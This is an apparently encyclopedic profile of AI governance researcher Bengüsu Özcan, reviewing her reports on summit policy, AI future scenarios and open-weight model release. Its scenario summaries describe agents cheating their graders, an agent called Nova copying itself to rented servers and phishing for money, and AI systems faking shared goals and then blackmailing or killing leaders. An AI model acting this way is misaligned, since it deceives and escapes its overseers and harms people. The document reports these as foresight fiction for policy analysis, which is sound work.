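# Bengüsu Özcan: career and publications on advanced AI policy

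## Education, earlier jobs and the role at the Centre for Future Generations

Bengüsu Özcan is a researcher in Istanbul who works on the governance of advanced AI. She had joined the Advanced AI team of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, by May 2024 and was still a member in December 2025. By June 2026 she was a researcher at Arq, the independent foundation that took over the team's work. In 2023 she co-founded AI Safety Türkiye, a volunteer community. Her main publications are joint reports for policymakers on possible futures for AI, the release of powerful models and Europe's readiness for future AI.

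CFG's stated purpose is to help policymakers anticipate and govern rapid technological change. Its subjects include AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. It used to call itself the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), and its papers from early 2024 carry that name. The think tank publishes reports, privately briefs officials in the European institutions and national governments, and convenes meetings. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, it counts citations of its research in official EU strategies among its successes.

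Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report Özcan wrote with colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and RAND Europe, uses a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), another report she co-wrote, is about these models. Dual use means usefulness for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A risk threshold is a level of capability or expected harm beyond which a model needs extra safeguards or should stay unreleased. A scenario is an internally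 consistent account of one possible future, which analysts use to test policies rather than to forecast. CFG's *AI Preparedness* is based on five scenarios its team wrote, ranging from stalled progress to AI that automates its own improvement.

### Education and earlier jobs

Özcan has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and psychology from Sabancı University in Istanbul and a master's in Quantitative Methods in the Social Sciences from Columbia University in New York. Her thesis examined how users perceive recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees next. These details come from her Centre for Future Generations staff profile, *Bengüsu Özcan*, which doesn't give her graduation years or thesis title.

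Özcan held several jobs during or after her degrees. Her profile lists industry roles and internships covering digital ad fraud (faking the clicks and views that advertisers pay for), product management, and monitoring and evaluation (checking whether a programme achieves its aims). For a year she was a member of the Global Scanning Network at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Scanning, in futures research, means collecting early signs of change. The last job before CFG that the profile mentions was as a recruitment analyst at a startup that worked on high-performance computing and had AI safety as its mission.

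The profile gives no dates and doesn't name the startup or any of the industry employers, so it is unclear what order the jobs came in, how long most of them lasted, and which were internships. Her year in Copenhagen gave her some practice in futures research before she worked on scenarios at CFG. The startup job brought her into contact with AI safety through hiring, and she returned to the subject in her community work.

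Outside her research she writes fiction: her books include several in Turkish and one science-fiction novel in English, *Ancient Man* (2022).

### AI Safety Türkiye

Özcan and Berke Çelik founded AI Safety Türkiye in 2023 as a meeting point for people in Turkey who worried about long-term risks from AI. The community has since widened its scope and, according to its *About* page, now deals with AI's present social effects, existential risks and the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Volunteers do all the work. As of February 2025, the community had no institutional affiliation or legal entity status. A group without legal status usually cannot employ staff or hold a grant in its own name.

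AI Safety Türkiye is a small community, with five people on its team page, that calls itself the first and most active of its kind in Turkey. According to its list of events, its volunteers have held meetups, given an introductory talk at Koç University and run a five-week course, Introduction to AI Governance, at least twice. By spring 2026 they had published 22 consecutive monthly issues of a Turkish-language newsletter. The community's home page, *A Turkish voice for the global AI safety and governance dialogue*, also features a three-part Turkish reading of the system card for Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. (A system card is the developer's own report on how a model behaved in testing.) An earlier blog post compared the EU's AI Act with the AI law Turkey was then considering. Özcan helped to start the community, but this work belongs to the community as a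 whole and isn't evidence of her own writing.

Özcan's title at AI Safety Türkiye has changed, and her position may have too. An older profile on the organisation's site, *Bengüsu Özcan*, lists her as co-founder and director. By June 2026, its *Our Team* page listed Çelik as co-founder and director, and Özcan as a co-founder who contributes to research and community work. The most likely explanation is that Çelik took over as director, but the two may also have been joint directors earlier.

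She still speaks for the community in public. In 2025 she was the featured speaker in a session on AI safety at an Istanbul summit for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. According to AI Safety Türkiye's *Effective Altruism Summit*, the session covered AI's effects on society and decision-making, the systemic risks of these changes, and the shortage of skilled people in AI safety. The last topic is closest to the community's purpose. With no staff or legal status, the group can do little about AI policy directly, but it can introduce students to a field that few Turkish institutions teach.

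AI Safety Türkiye also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to agree binding limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, and its *Blog* dates the announcement to 26 September 2025. AI Safety Türkiye's *Küresel Kırmızı Çizgiler Çağrısı* ("Call for Global Red Lines") argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people expected. It says that present models already tend to increase cybercrime and mislead users, and that experts warn stronger ones could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. It therefore calls on governments to draw clear lines now, and cites the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as proof that states can cooperate on a shared danger. The community rejects a general halt to AI development because it believes that preventing the risks is how people get to enjoy the benefits.

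That argument depends heavily on the treaty comparison, which is less convincing than the post suggests. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh fissile material, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and the post doesn't explain how one government would check that another was keeping to a red line. The comparison does support the weaker claim that rival states have sometimes accepted binding limits on weapons they could have built.

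The signature is the organisation's and does not prove that Özcan signed as an individual. The community also took part in closed sessions at the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, in London on 4 December 2025, where it again argued for binding rules. AI Safety Türkiye's *The Athens Roundtable* (2025) does not name those who attended, so it does not show whether Özcan was there.

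### The Advanced AI team

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives no date for Özcan's arrival, but her name is on a CFG briefing paper for a summit in May 2024, so she had joined by then. She worked from Istanbul, while the programme's head, Max Reddel, was in Brussels. Reddel had been at CFG since November 2022, first as a researcher on advanced AI and then as programme lead. CFG made his promotion public in *Announcing*.

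The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* lists eight team members: Reddel as director, Özcan and David Janků as researchers, Daan Juijn as researcher on computational governance, Eva Behrens and Bálint Pataki as researchers on policy, Alex Petropoulos as policy analyst, and Aaron Maniam as senior fellow. Janků worked on designing institutions for AI development in Europe and on mapping what experts disagree about. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, who joined as a fellow, turned technical safety research into policy recommendations, according to the Centre's short biographies.

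According to the Centre for Future Generations' staff profile, Özcan's role was to connect technical best practice with effective policy. The profile mentions scenario planning, international coordination, the dual-use side of advanced AI, risk thresholds, and recommendations for the AI summits, the series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023. The older AI Safety Türkiye profile also lists interests in safety standards and in security policy that works through the semiconductor industry. Policy can work through that industry because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which a government can track more easily than software.

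### Recommendations for the Seoul summit

*Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků, Özcan and Reddel, 2024) was the first paper under her name to bring these subjects together. It addressed the governments due to meet on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' web version lists Janků, Özcan and Reddel as authors, but not Behrens. The paper does not list individual contributions, and its positions are the group's.

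The paper built on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first summit, in Britain in November 2023. The signatories accepted that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of its risks call for international cooperation, but they had not agreed which systems counted as high-risk or what to do about them. The paper's five recommendations were meant to fill that gap, and three would have restricted what developers may build or release.

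The most drastic was a ban on "long-term planning agents" until someone proves them safe. The authors meant AI systems that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step plans, driven partly by rewards that humans set and partly by goals that the systems generate themselves and their makers cannot see. Such a system might drift from what people intend, and the authors wrote that existing tests can neither clearly document nor predict such goals. They therefore argued that developers should wait until they know how to build agents that are understandable, transparent and fully controllable. This precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on developers and delays the benefits of the technology.

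The paper defines the systems to be banned partly by their hidden internal goals, but also says that nobody can reliably detect such goals, and it does not address the difficulty this creates. A regulator could not test whether the ban covers a given system. It would have to rely on something observable, such as how long a task the system can carry out unaided, and that would catch many useful tools along with the dangerous ones. The paper cites Devin, an early autonomous software engineer, as a sign of how quickly the field was moving. Developers have since gone much further in that direction. By June 2026, according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), a page by a group of AI researchers, think-tankers and investors, AI was writing most of the software at the leading laboratories and beginning to run its own research.

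The authors based their second recommendation on something a regulator can measure. They proposed that governments treat as high-risk any model whose training takes 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) or more. A floating point operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and the FLOP count is the total over the whole training run. The most capable models need far more FLOP than others do, so a FLOP threshold covers only a few models. The authors drew on two existing rules. Reporting requirements began at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and at 10^26, ten times higher, in an American executive order, and the authors chose the stricter figure.

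Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two changes over time. As algorithms and chips improve, a given ability takes less computation to reach, which is why Behrens and colleagues wanted governments to lower the threshold periodically. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the outset would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss a model that had it. But according to the opening note in the web version, the figure marks the "unknown frontier", beyond which nobody knows how capable or how safe a model is, so the threshold should rise once models above it turn out to be safe.

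These two instructions can be reconciled, since one corrects for efficiency and the other for experience. But the authors don't say how much evidence of safety offsets how much algorithmic progress, or who decides, and a regulator would need to know both to apply the instructions together. A threshold based on capability or expected harm would avoid part of the problem, but would be much harder to measure than a FLOP count.

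The third recommendation was that governments should prohibit developers from open-sourcing any model at or above the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but using one for persuasion, cyberattacks or biological weapons can be fairly cheap once the code and weights are public. The authors expected the ban to do little damage to science, because most research on open models involves systems well below the threshold. But if governments lower the threshold every few years, as the second recommendation asks, the ban will cover more of the models that researchers use without incident. *Beyond the Binary*, the later report on open-weight models, promises "a nuanced path" in its subtitle, which is far from a flat prohibition.

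The last two recommendations concerned the summits. The authors wanted governments to meet twice a year, invite more countries, and choose a host to follow France, which was due to hold the next one. Regular meetings would let governments keep up with a field that changes within months. The authors also wanted the agenda to stay on catastrophic risk, including large-scale misuse, an international arms race, and accidents with AI that humans no longer control. They wrote that experts worry any of these could end in human extinction, and that the dangers cross borders. They also gave a diplomatic reason for the narrow agenda, which was that only the most advanced models pose such risks, so a summit limited to those models would barely affect each country's freedom to regulate the rest of its AI sector.

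### The move to Arq

In December 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) still listed CFG as Özcan's affiliation. By May 2026, CFG had announced that its Advanced AI work would move to a new foundation, Arq, under Reddel's leadership.

CFG's board said it made the decision because preparing for AGI had grown from a niche concern into a mainstream priority in the European institutions, and such a fast-moving field deserved its own institution. Arq is financially and operationally independent of CFG. It continues the existing work and plans to expand into institutional readiness and societal resilience. CFG still includes AI among the technologies it covers. CFG announced the transfer of a "portfolio of work" and named only Reddel, so the announcement doesn't show which researchers also moved to Arq.

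Juijn and Petropoulos certainly did. By June 2026 Juijn was Arq's director of research and Petropoulos its chief of staff, according to their author biographies in Europe 2031, a fictional account of Europe's decline that they helped write. That month the CFG programme page still listed Özcan as an Advanced AI researcher, but it also listed Juijn and Petropoulos under their old titles. CFG had evidently not updated the page, so her listing is not evidence that she stayed.

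Better evidence comes from *AI Safety Lightning Talks*, AI Safety Türkiye's notice for an event in Istanbul on Saturday 20 June, which introduces her as "Frontier AI Governance Researcher at Arq Foundation". The notice gives no year, but 20 June fell on a Saturday in 2026 and had not done so since 2020, long before Arq existed. She was to talk about how she had shaped her career in AI governance. An event notice is usually weak evidence of someone's employment, but she co-founded the community that organised this event, so it is unlikely to have got her job wrong.

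## Five scenarios for advanced AI

*Advanced AI: Possible futures*, which the Centre for Future Generations dated 10 July 2025, lists Özcan first among its four authors. The others are Daan Juijn; Jakob Graabak, who directed the centre's technology foresight; and Sam Bogerd, who led the project. The paper contains five stories about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, each with two endings. It doesn't identify who wrote which part, so the stories and the opinions in them belong to all four.

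### How the authors built the scenarios

The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team began with older exercises, including Shell's energy scenarios, the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use, and *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 story about AI by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the Centre for Future Generations' methodology notes, the team then drew up 25 parameters. Each parameter is something uncertain about the world that would change a major decision, such as where billions in AI investment go.

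They cut the 25 to nine by keeping those that depended least on one another. They dropped a global economic crisis because it matters mainly by reducing AI developers' funding, and job losses because these follow largely from how autonomous AI systems become. Four of the nine concern the technology: whether AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks, whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether safeguards prevent misuse on a huge scale, and whether anyone knows how to align systems too capable for humans to check. Three concern developers: whether America's lead over China is under a year, whether one developer is a year ahead of all the others, and whether anyone has released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. The last two concern governments: whether the United States and China have each launched a giant project to beat the other, and whether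 at least 20 countries or regions, including those two and the EU, have bound themselves to restrict the most powerful models.

The next step was morphological analysis, which means listing the values each parameter can take, forming every combination, and discarding those that make no sense. The nine yes-or-no parameters gave 2^9 = 512 combinations. Özcan and her co-authors looked for pairs and triples of answers that could not or need not go together, rather than checking each combination. Each pair they ruled out covered 128 combinations. One such pair was a US–China arms race without automated AI research. They reasoned that governments wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority unless it was speeding up its own development. That is debatable, since states have raced to build many weapons that don't improve themselves.

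The Arms Race scenario shows how the authors turned a set of answers into a story. They answered yes to US–China rivalry, automated AI research and a narrow American lead, and no to a treaty. With those four answers fixed, the five remaining yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations. The authors had also ruled out any world that combined a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead and no treaty, which halves that to 16. They gave a variant its own story only if a different answer on, say, open-weight models or alignment would change what a policymaker ought to do. In the resulting scenario, two governments are racing, neither is far ahead, and no agreement restrains them.

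The notes first define a narrow American lead as less than a year, but their explanation of the front-runner rule defines it as at least a year. Under the first definition, the rule is almost a logical necessity, because no American developer can be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. Under the second, it would exclude a possible world in which one American company is far ahead. Readers can correct the mistake, but it is a reminder that the filtering was done by hand and relied on judgement, and that the figure of 512 makes it look more rigorous than it was.

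The surviving combinations fell into about ten groups, and the authors drafted a year-by-year story for each. They then borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a question over several rounds. Experts received a draft in September 2024, joined feedback sessions that November, and in some cases sent further comments until April 2025. CFG counts 20 experts and names 18, including Kokotajlo, Jeff Alstott of RAND and three of CFG's own senior fellows. The authors excluded anyone employed in the AI industry to keep out commercial interests. In the early drafts, an arms race always led to acute conflict. The authors added the second, more peaceful ending because reviewers thought rival states might behave more cautiously.

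### The five stories

The five scenarios differ along two axes, how fast AI progresses and how far its development is concentrated in a few hands. The table gives their starting assumptions.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Who controls it | Relations between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and agents stay unreliable on long tasks | Many developers, with small open models spreading | A US–China trade war, but no AI arms race |
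| Big AI | Agents do skilled work under human supervision | A few American companies | The US controls the chip supply and China cannot catch up |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development faster than anyone can align it | American and Chinese companies | An accident pushes rivals to cooperate |
| Arms Race | AI writes most software and directs military operations | Secret state-backed projects | Open US–China rivalry centred on Taiwan |
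| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent | National champions, and eventually the AI systems | Both governments back their champions at the expense of safety |

In Plateau, developers use up the good text on the internet, and agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. American investment dries up. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In the ending A Bright Winter, the gamble fails, AI shares crash, and people keep using cheap AI products that steadily improve. In Decentralised Mayhem, it succeeds, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar strength, and a research collective removes its safeguards. Automated hacking follows, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. Europe does better in Plateau than in most of the other scenarios: by the end of 2025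 one member state's leading AI company has almost caught up with the Americans and the Chinese. That didn't happen, and Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues still expect AI's wealth and leverage to concentrate outside Europe by default (*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, 2026).

The Big AI scenario exists in two versions. In the PDF, three American companies hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. In one ending, agents do an estimated 40% of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. In the other, Silicon Blackmail, the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe over a data protection law, and the EU waters the law down. In the web version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the EU refuses to yield, American firms pause their services there, and Europe struggles to keep essential systems running. Readers of the two versions would therefore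 draw different lessons about European resolve. The web version's milder ending also gives Europe a competitive AI company of its own, which the PDF does not. The PDF's summary of Big AI mentions a deepfake crisis that appears only in the web story, so the PDF is probably the revised version.

In Licensed Utopia and Unstable Pause, diplomacy depends on an accident. FrontierAI releases an agent called Nova in September 2027. A user tells it to make fast money trading cryptocurrency, and Nova copies itself to rented servers and earns about $140,000, mostly by phishing, before the company and the American military shut it down. The sum is trivial, but the incident makes governments take the danger seriously. They jointly fund alignment research, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the computing capacity in its new "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) to safety work. In 2029 the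 United States and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, though not from building them. Licensed Utopia continues with a treaty, inspections and a 25% tax on licensed companies, with the revenue shared among treaty states. In Unstable Pause, the agreement hinders safety research because European laboratories can no longer study the models they are trying to make safe.

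Arms Race starts with a secret American project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a Chinese counterpart. China steals American model weights in 2027, and the United States retaliates by barring European makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from selling to China. The EU gets no warning and can do little about it, since it depends on American AI and American help for Ukraine. In July 2028 China proposes a pause on military AI, but the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. Hot War ends with strikes on data centres and a nuclear threat. In Multipolar World the two powers step back from a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, and the EU and some neutral countries supply auditors. Europe then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and obtains the right to build its own advanced AI.

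Take-off is the most extreme of the five scenarios. By the summer of 2028, AI agents have taken over research at FrontierAI and at a Chinese rival, UnboundAI. Europe has given up on an AI champion of its own and relies largely on free Chinese models. A terrorist group uses one of UnboundAI's models to make a virus, which kills a few people before a lockdown contains it. The scenario has two endings, and Europe has no separate fate in either. In The Cognitive Revolution, people become rich and mostly stop working, while AI systems make the decisions. In Loss of Control, the systems have only been pretending to share human goals. They kill or blackmail leaders, negotiate among themselves and build a single successor, and by 2196 about 220 million people live in comfortable enclaves they are not allowed to leave.

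### Rules that take years

In *The closing window for AI governance*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, the same four authors described what they thought the scenarios had in common. Their main point is that rules take years to make, while the technology changes in months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, will be difficult to amend, and doesn't cover defence, disruption of the labour market or the concentration of power. The paper cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in training grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times more efficient, and multiplies the two to get a yearly gain of 12 to 15 times. At the lower rate, the gain over three years is 12^3, or about 1,700 times. The paper calls this a gain in "effective capability", which is too strong, because it is a gain in effective computation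 and nobody expects a model's ability to grow by the same factor.

They also conclude that AI may speed up its own progress, that safeguards relying on human feedback will weaken as systems become more capable, and that whoever controls chips, models and data centres may gain unusual power. Societies should therefore strengthen their defences to keep the benefits of open technology, and governments should employ more technical experts, revise rules faster and include numbers in their foresight work. They also say the AI Act may have come too early and tied institutions to a path that AI won't follow. They seem to think the main problem is that the law is hard to change, which would explain why they criticise rulemaking as both too slow and too early. But they don't describe how the EU, with its 27 member states, would revise a law in months.

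The Centre for Future Generations' press release for the project, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, makes a bolder claim in its title. One of the scenarios, A Bright Winter, mostly contradicts that claim. By 2029 in this scenario, people increasingly see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". The slower pace has given most people time to adapt, large organisations have coped with the rise in cybercrime, and the investment bust has passed as the dot-com bust did. A minister who had planned for ordinary technological change would have done fairly well.

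One could reply that doctors, coders and schools have all changed how they work by then, and that existing AI is enough to cause that. This is true, but it makes "business as usual" mean "nothing changes", which hardly any policymaker expects. Ten stories also can't show that an eleventh is impossible, especially when their authors declined to say how likely any of them is. The web version's list of key takeaways words the same point as "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is about the most the evidence supports.

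### Predictions and the record

The paper presents its numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Some are for dates that have now passed, though, and comparing them with what happened shows which assumptions have held up.

In Plateau, the largest public models of mid-2026 have taken "well over" 10^27 FLOP to train. The projection starts from xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and multiplies by 2.5 for the first year, which gives about 1.2 × 10^27 for 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Another company may still have trained a model above 10^27, but the scenario's picture of ever-larger training runs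 at the frontier doesn't fit Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that compute.

In the Decentralised Mayhem scenario, governments ban the open publication of models trained above 10^26 FLOP, but a model like those Claude models would still be legal to publish. The authors warn that the amount of computation used to train a model may not reflect its capability.

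A second prediction concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In Take-off, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic work at the leading American companies by mid-2026, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because there are too few chips to run all the experiments. In Big AI, the same 50% speed-up comes a few months earlier. A reader who saw this speed-up in 2026 therefore couldn't tell from it which scenario was happening, even though the two call for very different policies. The evidence on the speed-up is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their methods achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

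That sounds like the Big AI scenario, in which AI remains unable to do original science. But AI has already done original work in mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. Plateau, in which progress has flattened further by late 2026, has been the least accurate of the five scenarios so far.

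The third prediction is wrong, or at best careless. The PDF of Big AI has European gigafactories opening from early 2026 with as much computing capacity as the largest American data centres, yet in the second half of 2025 in the same story, member states are still arguing over where to put them. The web version has the first gigafactory nearing completion in 2027. In April 2026 the Centre for Future Generations put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5% and recommended special zones with quicker permits to encourage more construction.

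### Who chooses the futures

A small set of vivid stories can sway its readers. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less probable, since more things have to come true. Readers may also treat the stories as the only possible futures and prepare for nothing else.

Özcan and her co-authors saw part of this problem. They gave the scenarios no likelihoods because they wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions leading to it, without ranking the futures. They acknowledge that people differ about what is plausible, and say they held structured discussions to challenge their own assumptions and hoped the outside experts would find blind spots. They chose scenarios for usefulness as well as plausibility, and kept the number small to avoid overwhelming readers.

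Özcan and her co-authors left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That choice is sensible for preparing for trouble, but it makes the scenarios a poor basis for deciding whether to allow such models at all, because they describe the harm in full detail and the benefit mainly in smaller or older models. Omitting likelihoods makes this worse, since readers can't see that a missing future may be more probable than one in the set. The choice of experts also tilts the scenarios toward risk, since many of the experts came from groups that study rapid or dangerous AI progress. The team concedes that some perspectives may be missing.

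### Money, reception and a test of policies

The scenarios brought in a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose small grants programme funded 42 of 654 applicants in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists Özcan as the recipient of $30,000 to raise awareness of AGI among EU policymakers. The blog's author liked how Americans had received *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo and others, and saw the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) as doing something similar for Europe. By contrast, CFG's own appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, presented five scenarios as an improvement on any single story.

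The appeal was for money beyond the ACX grant, to expand a dashboard matching the scenarios with indicators such as world GDP and unemployment, and to hold more workshops and private briefings. CFG's final report, dated 30 July 2026, covers only the $30,000, which came to €25,613 after fees. Of this, €25,035 paid for four months of a foresight analyst's time. Little or none therefore went to Özcan, whose title was Advanced AI researcher. CFG says it briefed officials from the European Commission, national governments and international organisations. It says it also worked on the dashboard, but the main output it lists is a set of policy recommendations.

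There is little evidence that the scenarios have been influential. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of the thinking on AI and jobs. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, summarised the scenarios for a general audience without criticising them. Governments want this kind of tool. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reported that Britain's Government Office for Science had published five AI scenarios of its own for testing policy, but nothing connects them to CFG's.

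The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) itself made the most substantial use of the scenarios, in *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026. CFG's online Policy Explorer lists six authors for the report: David Janků, Sam Bogerd, Luka Ignac, Max Reddel, Daan Juijn and Fabio Marinello. Özcan isn't one of them, although she helped to write the scenarios it depends on. The team collected more than forty policy options for Europe. Evaluators rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios, stated how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. The team kept twenty options, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside to it in some scenario.

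The Centre for Future Generations rates a single European capital market as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where the ability to raise large sums decides who can compete, and less urgent in Plateau, where the money would go more into using AI than building it. It also rates the measure as very urgent, very difficult and low in political feasibility. Other options include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and researching ways to make open models harder to misuse.

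Looking for policies that work in every scenario is reasonable when no one knows which scenario will occur, and it doesn't require estimating likelihoods. It also favours measures that Europe would want anyway. Many of the twenty, such as cheaper capital and less dependence on imported energy, would be on the list even if AI stopped improving. The ratings are also the evaluators' judgements, and if all five scenarios leave out the same possibility, a policy can score well in every one and still fail.

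## When to release open-weight models

The five scenarios treat powerful open-weight models mainly as a source of trouble. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, considers when developers should release such models anyway. CFG published the report in July 2025, and a preprint followed in February 2026. The three made the same case more briefly in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article for Transformer, an online publication about AI.

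The later report recommends that developers publish the weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This is softer than the position Özcan and Reddel took in May 2024, when they backed a ban on open release at or above 10^25 FLOP. The later report sets no compute limit and looks at what a model can do. But developers still bear the burden of proof, so how much softer the new position is depends on how hard that evidence is to provide.

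### The argument for conditions

The paper starts with the benefits of open weights. They give startups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise get, let outside researchers study a model directly, and put pressure on companies that sell closed models. The paper acknowledges that the economic evidence is thin and borrows estimates from neighbouring fields. One study it cites projects that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run. These borrowed estimates are of little use for judging AI models, because programmers can read and correct open-source code line by line, but nobody can do that with billions of weights.

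Better evidence came a year later from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests from July 2026. On tasks that both models solved every time, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Users can also run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and no company can take it away.

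That permanence is also dangerous, because a developer can change or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be harmful, but nobody can recall published weights. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and this takes little money or expertise. People sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for something harmless, and standard tests often miss the change. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts thousands whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

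Özcan and co-authors concede that nobody has yet misused an open model to cause a widespread catastrophe, but say this is no evidence of safety. That claim is too strong, because years of releases without a catastrophe are some evidence that models of that strength are safe, though not that much stronger ones are. There has been serious crime since they wrote this. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

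### Who decides now

The last premise is that each developer decides alone. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks that July, and *Beyond the Binary* calls it functionally similar and even more capable. The comparison shows that no common standard applied to both models. It doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a model would help with weapons, as the paper partly acknowledges.

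The article's main example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety tests. Under controlled conditions, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. The company then released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible, but objected that the company used its own framework, had no outside oversight and measured risk against a baseline that keeps changing.

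Small increases in danger can add up to a large one when each new model is judged against those already released. If each model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and each developer calls the difference insubstantial, then after ten releases the danger has grown by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and nobody has broken the rule. OpenAI's comparison still makes sense for a company acting alone, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is available to download. Only a standard that developers share can stop this gradual increase, and this is probably the best argument for having one.

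Governments had not supplied such a standard. The table gives the position in July 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* describes it.

| Place | Main rules | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act and a new voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | The code recommends core safety measures before any release, because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards |
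| US | Voluntary guidelines; President Trump had revoked the earlier reporting rules in January 2025 | No binding rule |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, from 2023 | The measures cover open and closed models, but deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights |
| UK | No dedicated AI law, but a government institute that tests advanced models | No specific rule |

The EU came closest to a safety rule for open models, but even there, the authors worried that regulators would examine closed models rigorously and let similar open ones through with little oversight. The United States has since adopted much the same arrangement as policy. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the White House is asking makers of the most cyber-capable closed American models to submit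 them for voluntary testing before release. The new framework exempts American open-weight models, even though their makers cannot withdraw them after release.

### Safeguards, institutions and tiers

One of three proposals from Özcan and her co-authors is that developers and funders invest in safeguards that still work after publication, such as models that resist tampering or have "unlearned" dangerous knowledge. They concede that critics have found such methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but argue that it is too early to dismiss the methods. That is a fair case for research, but nobody can base a release decision on these safeguards yet.

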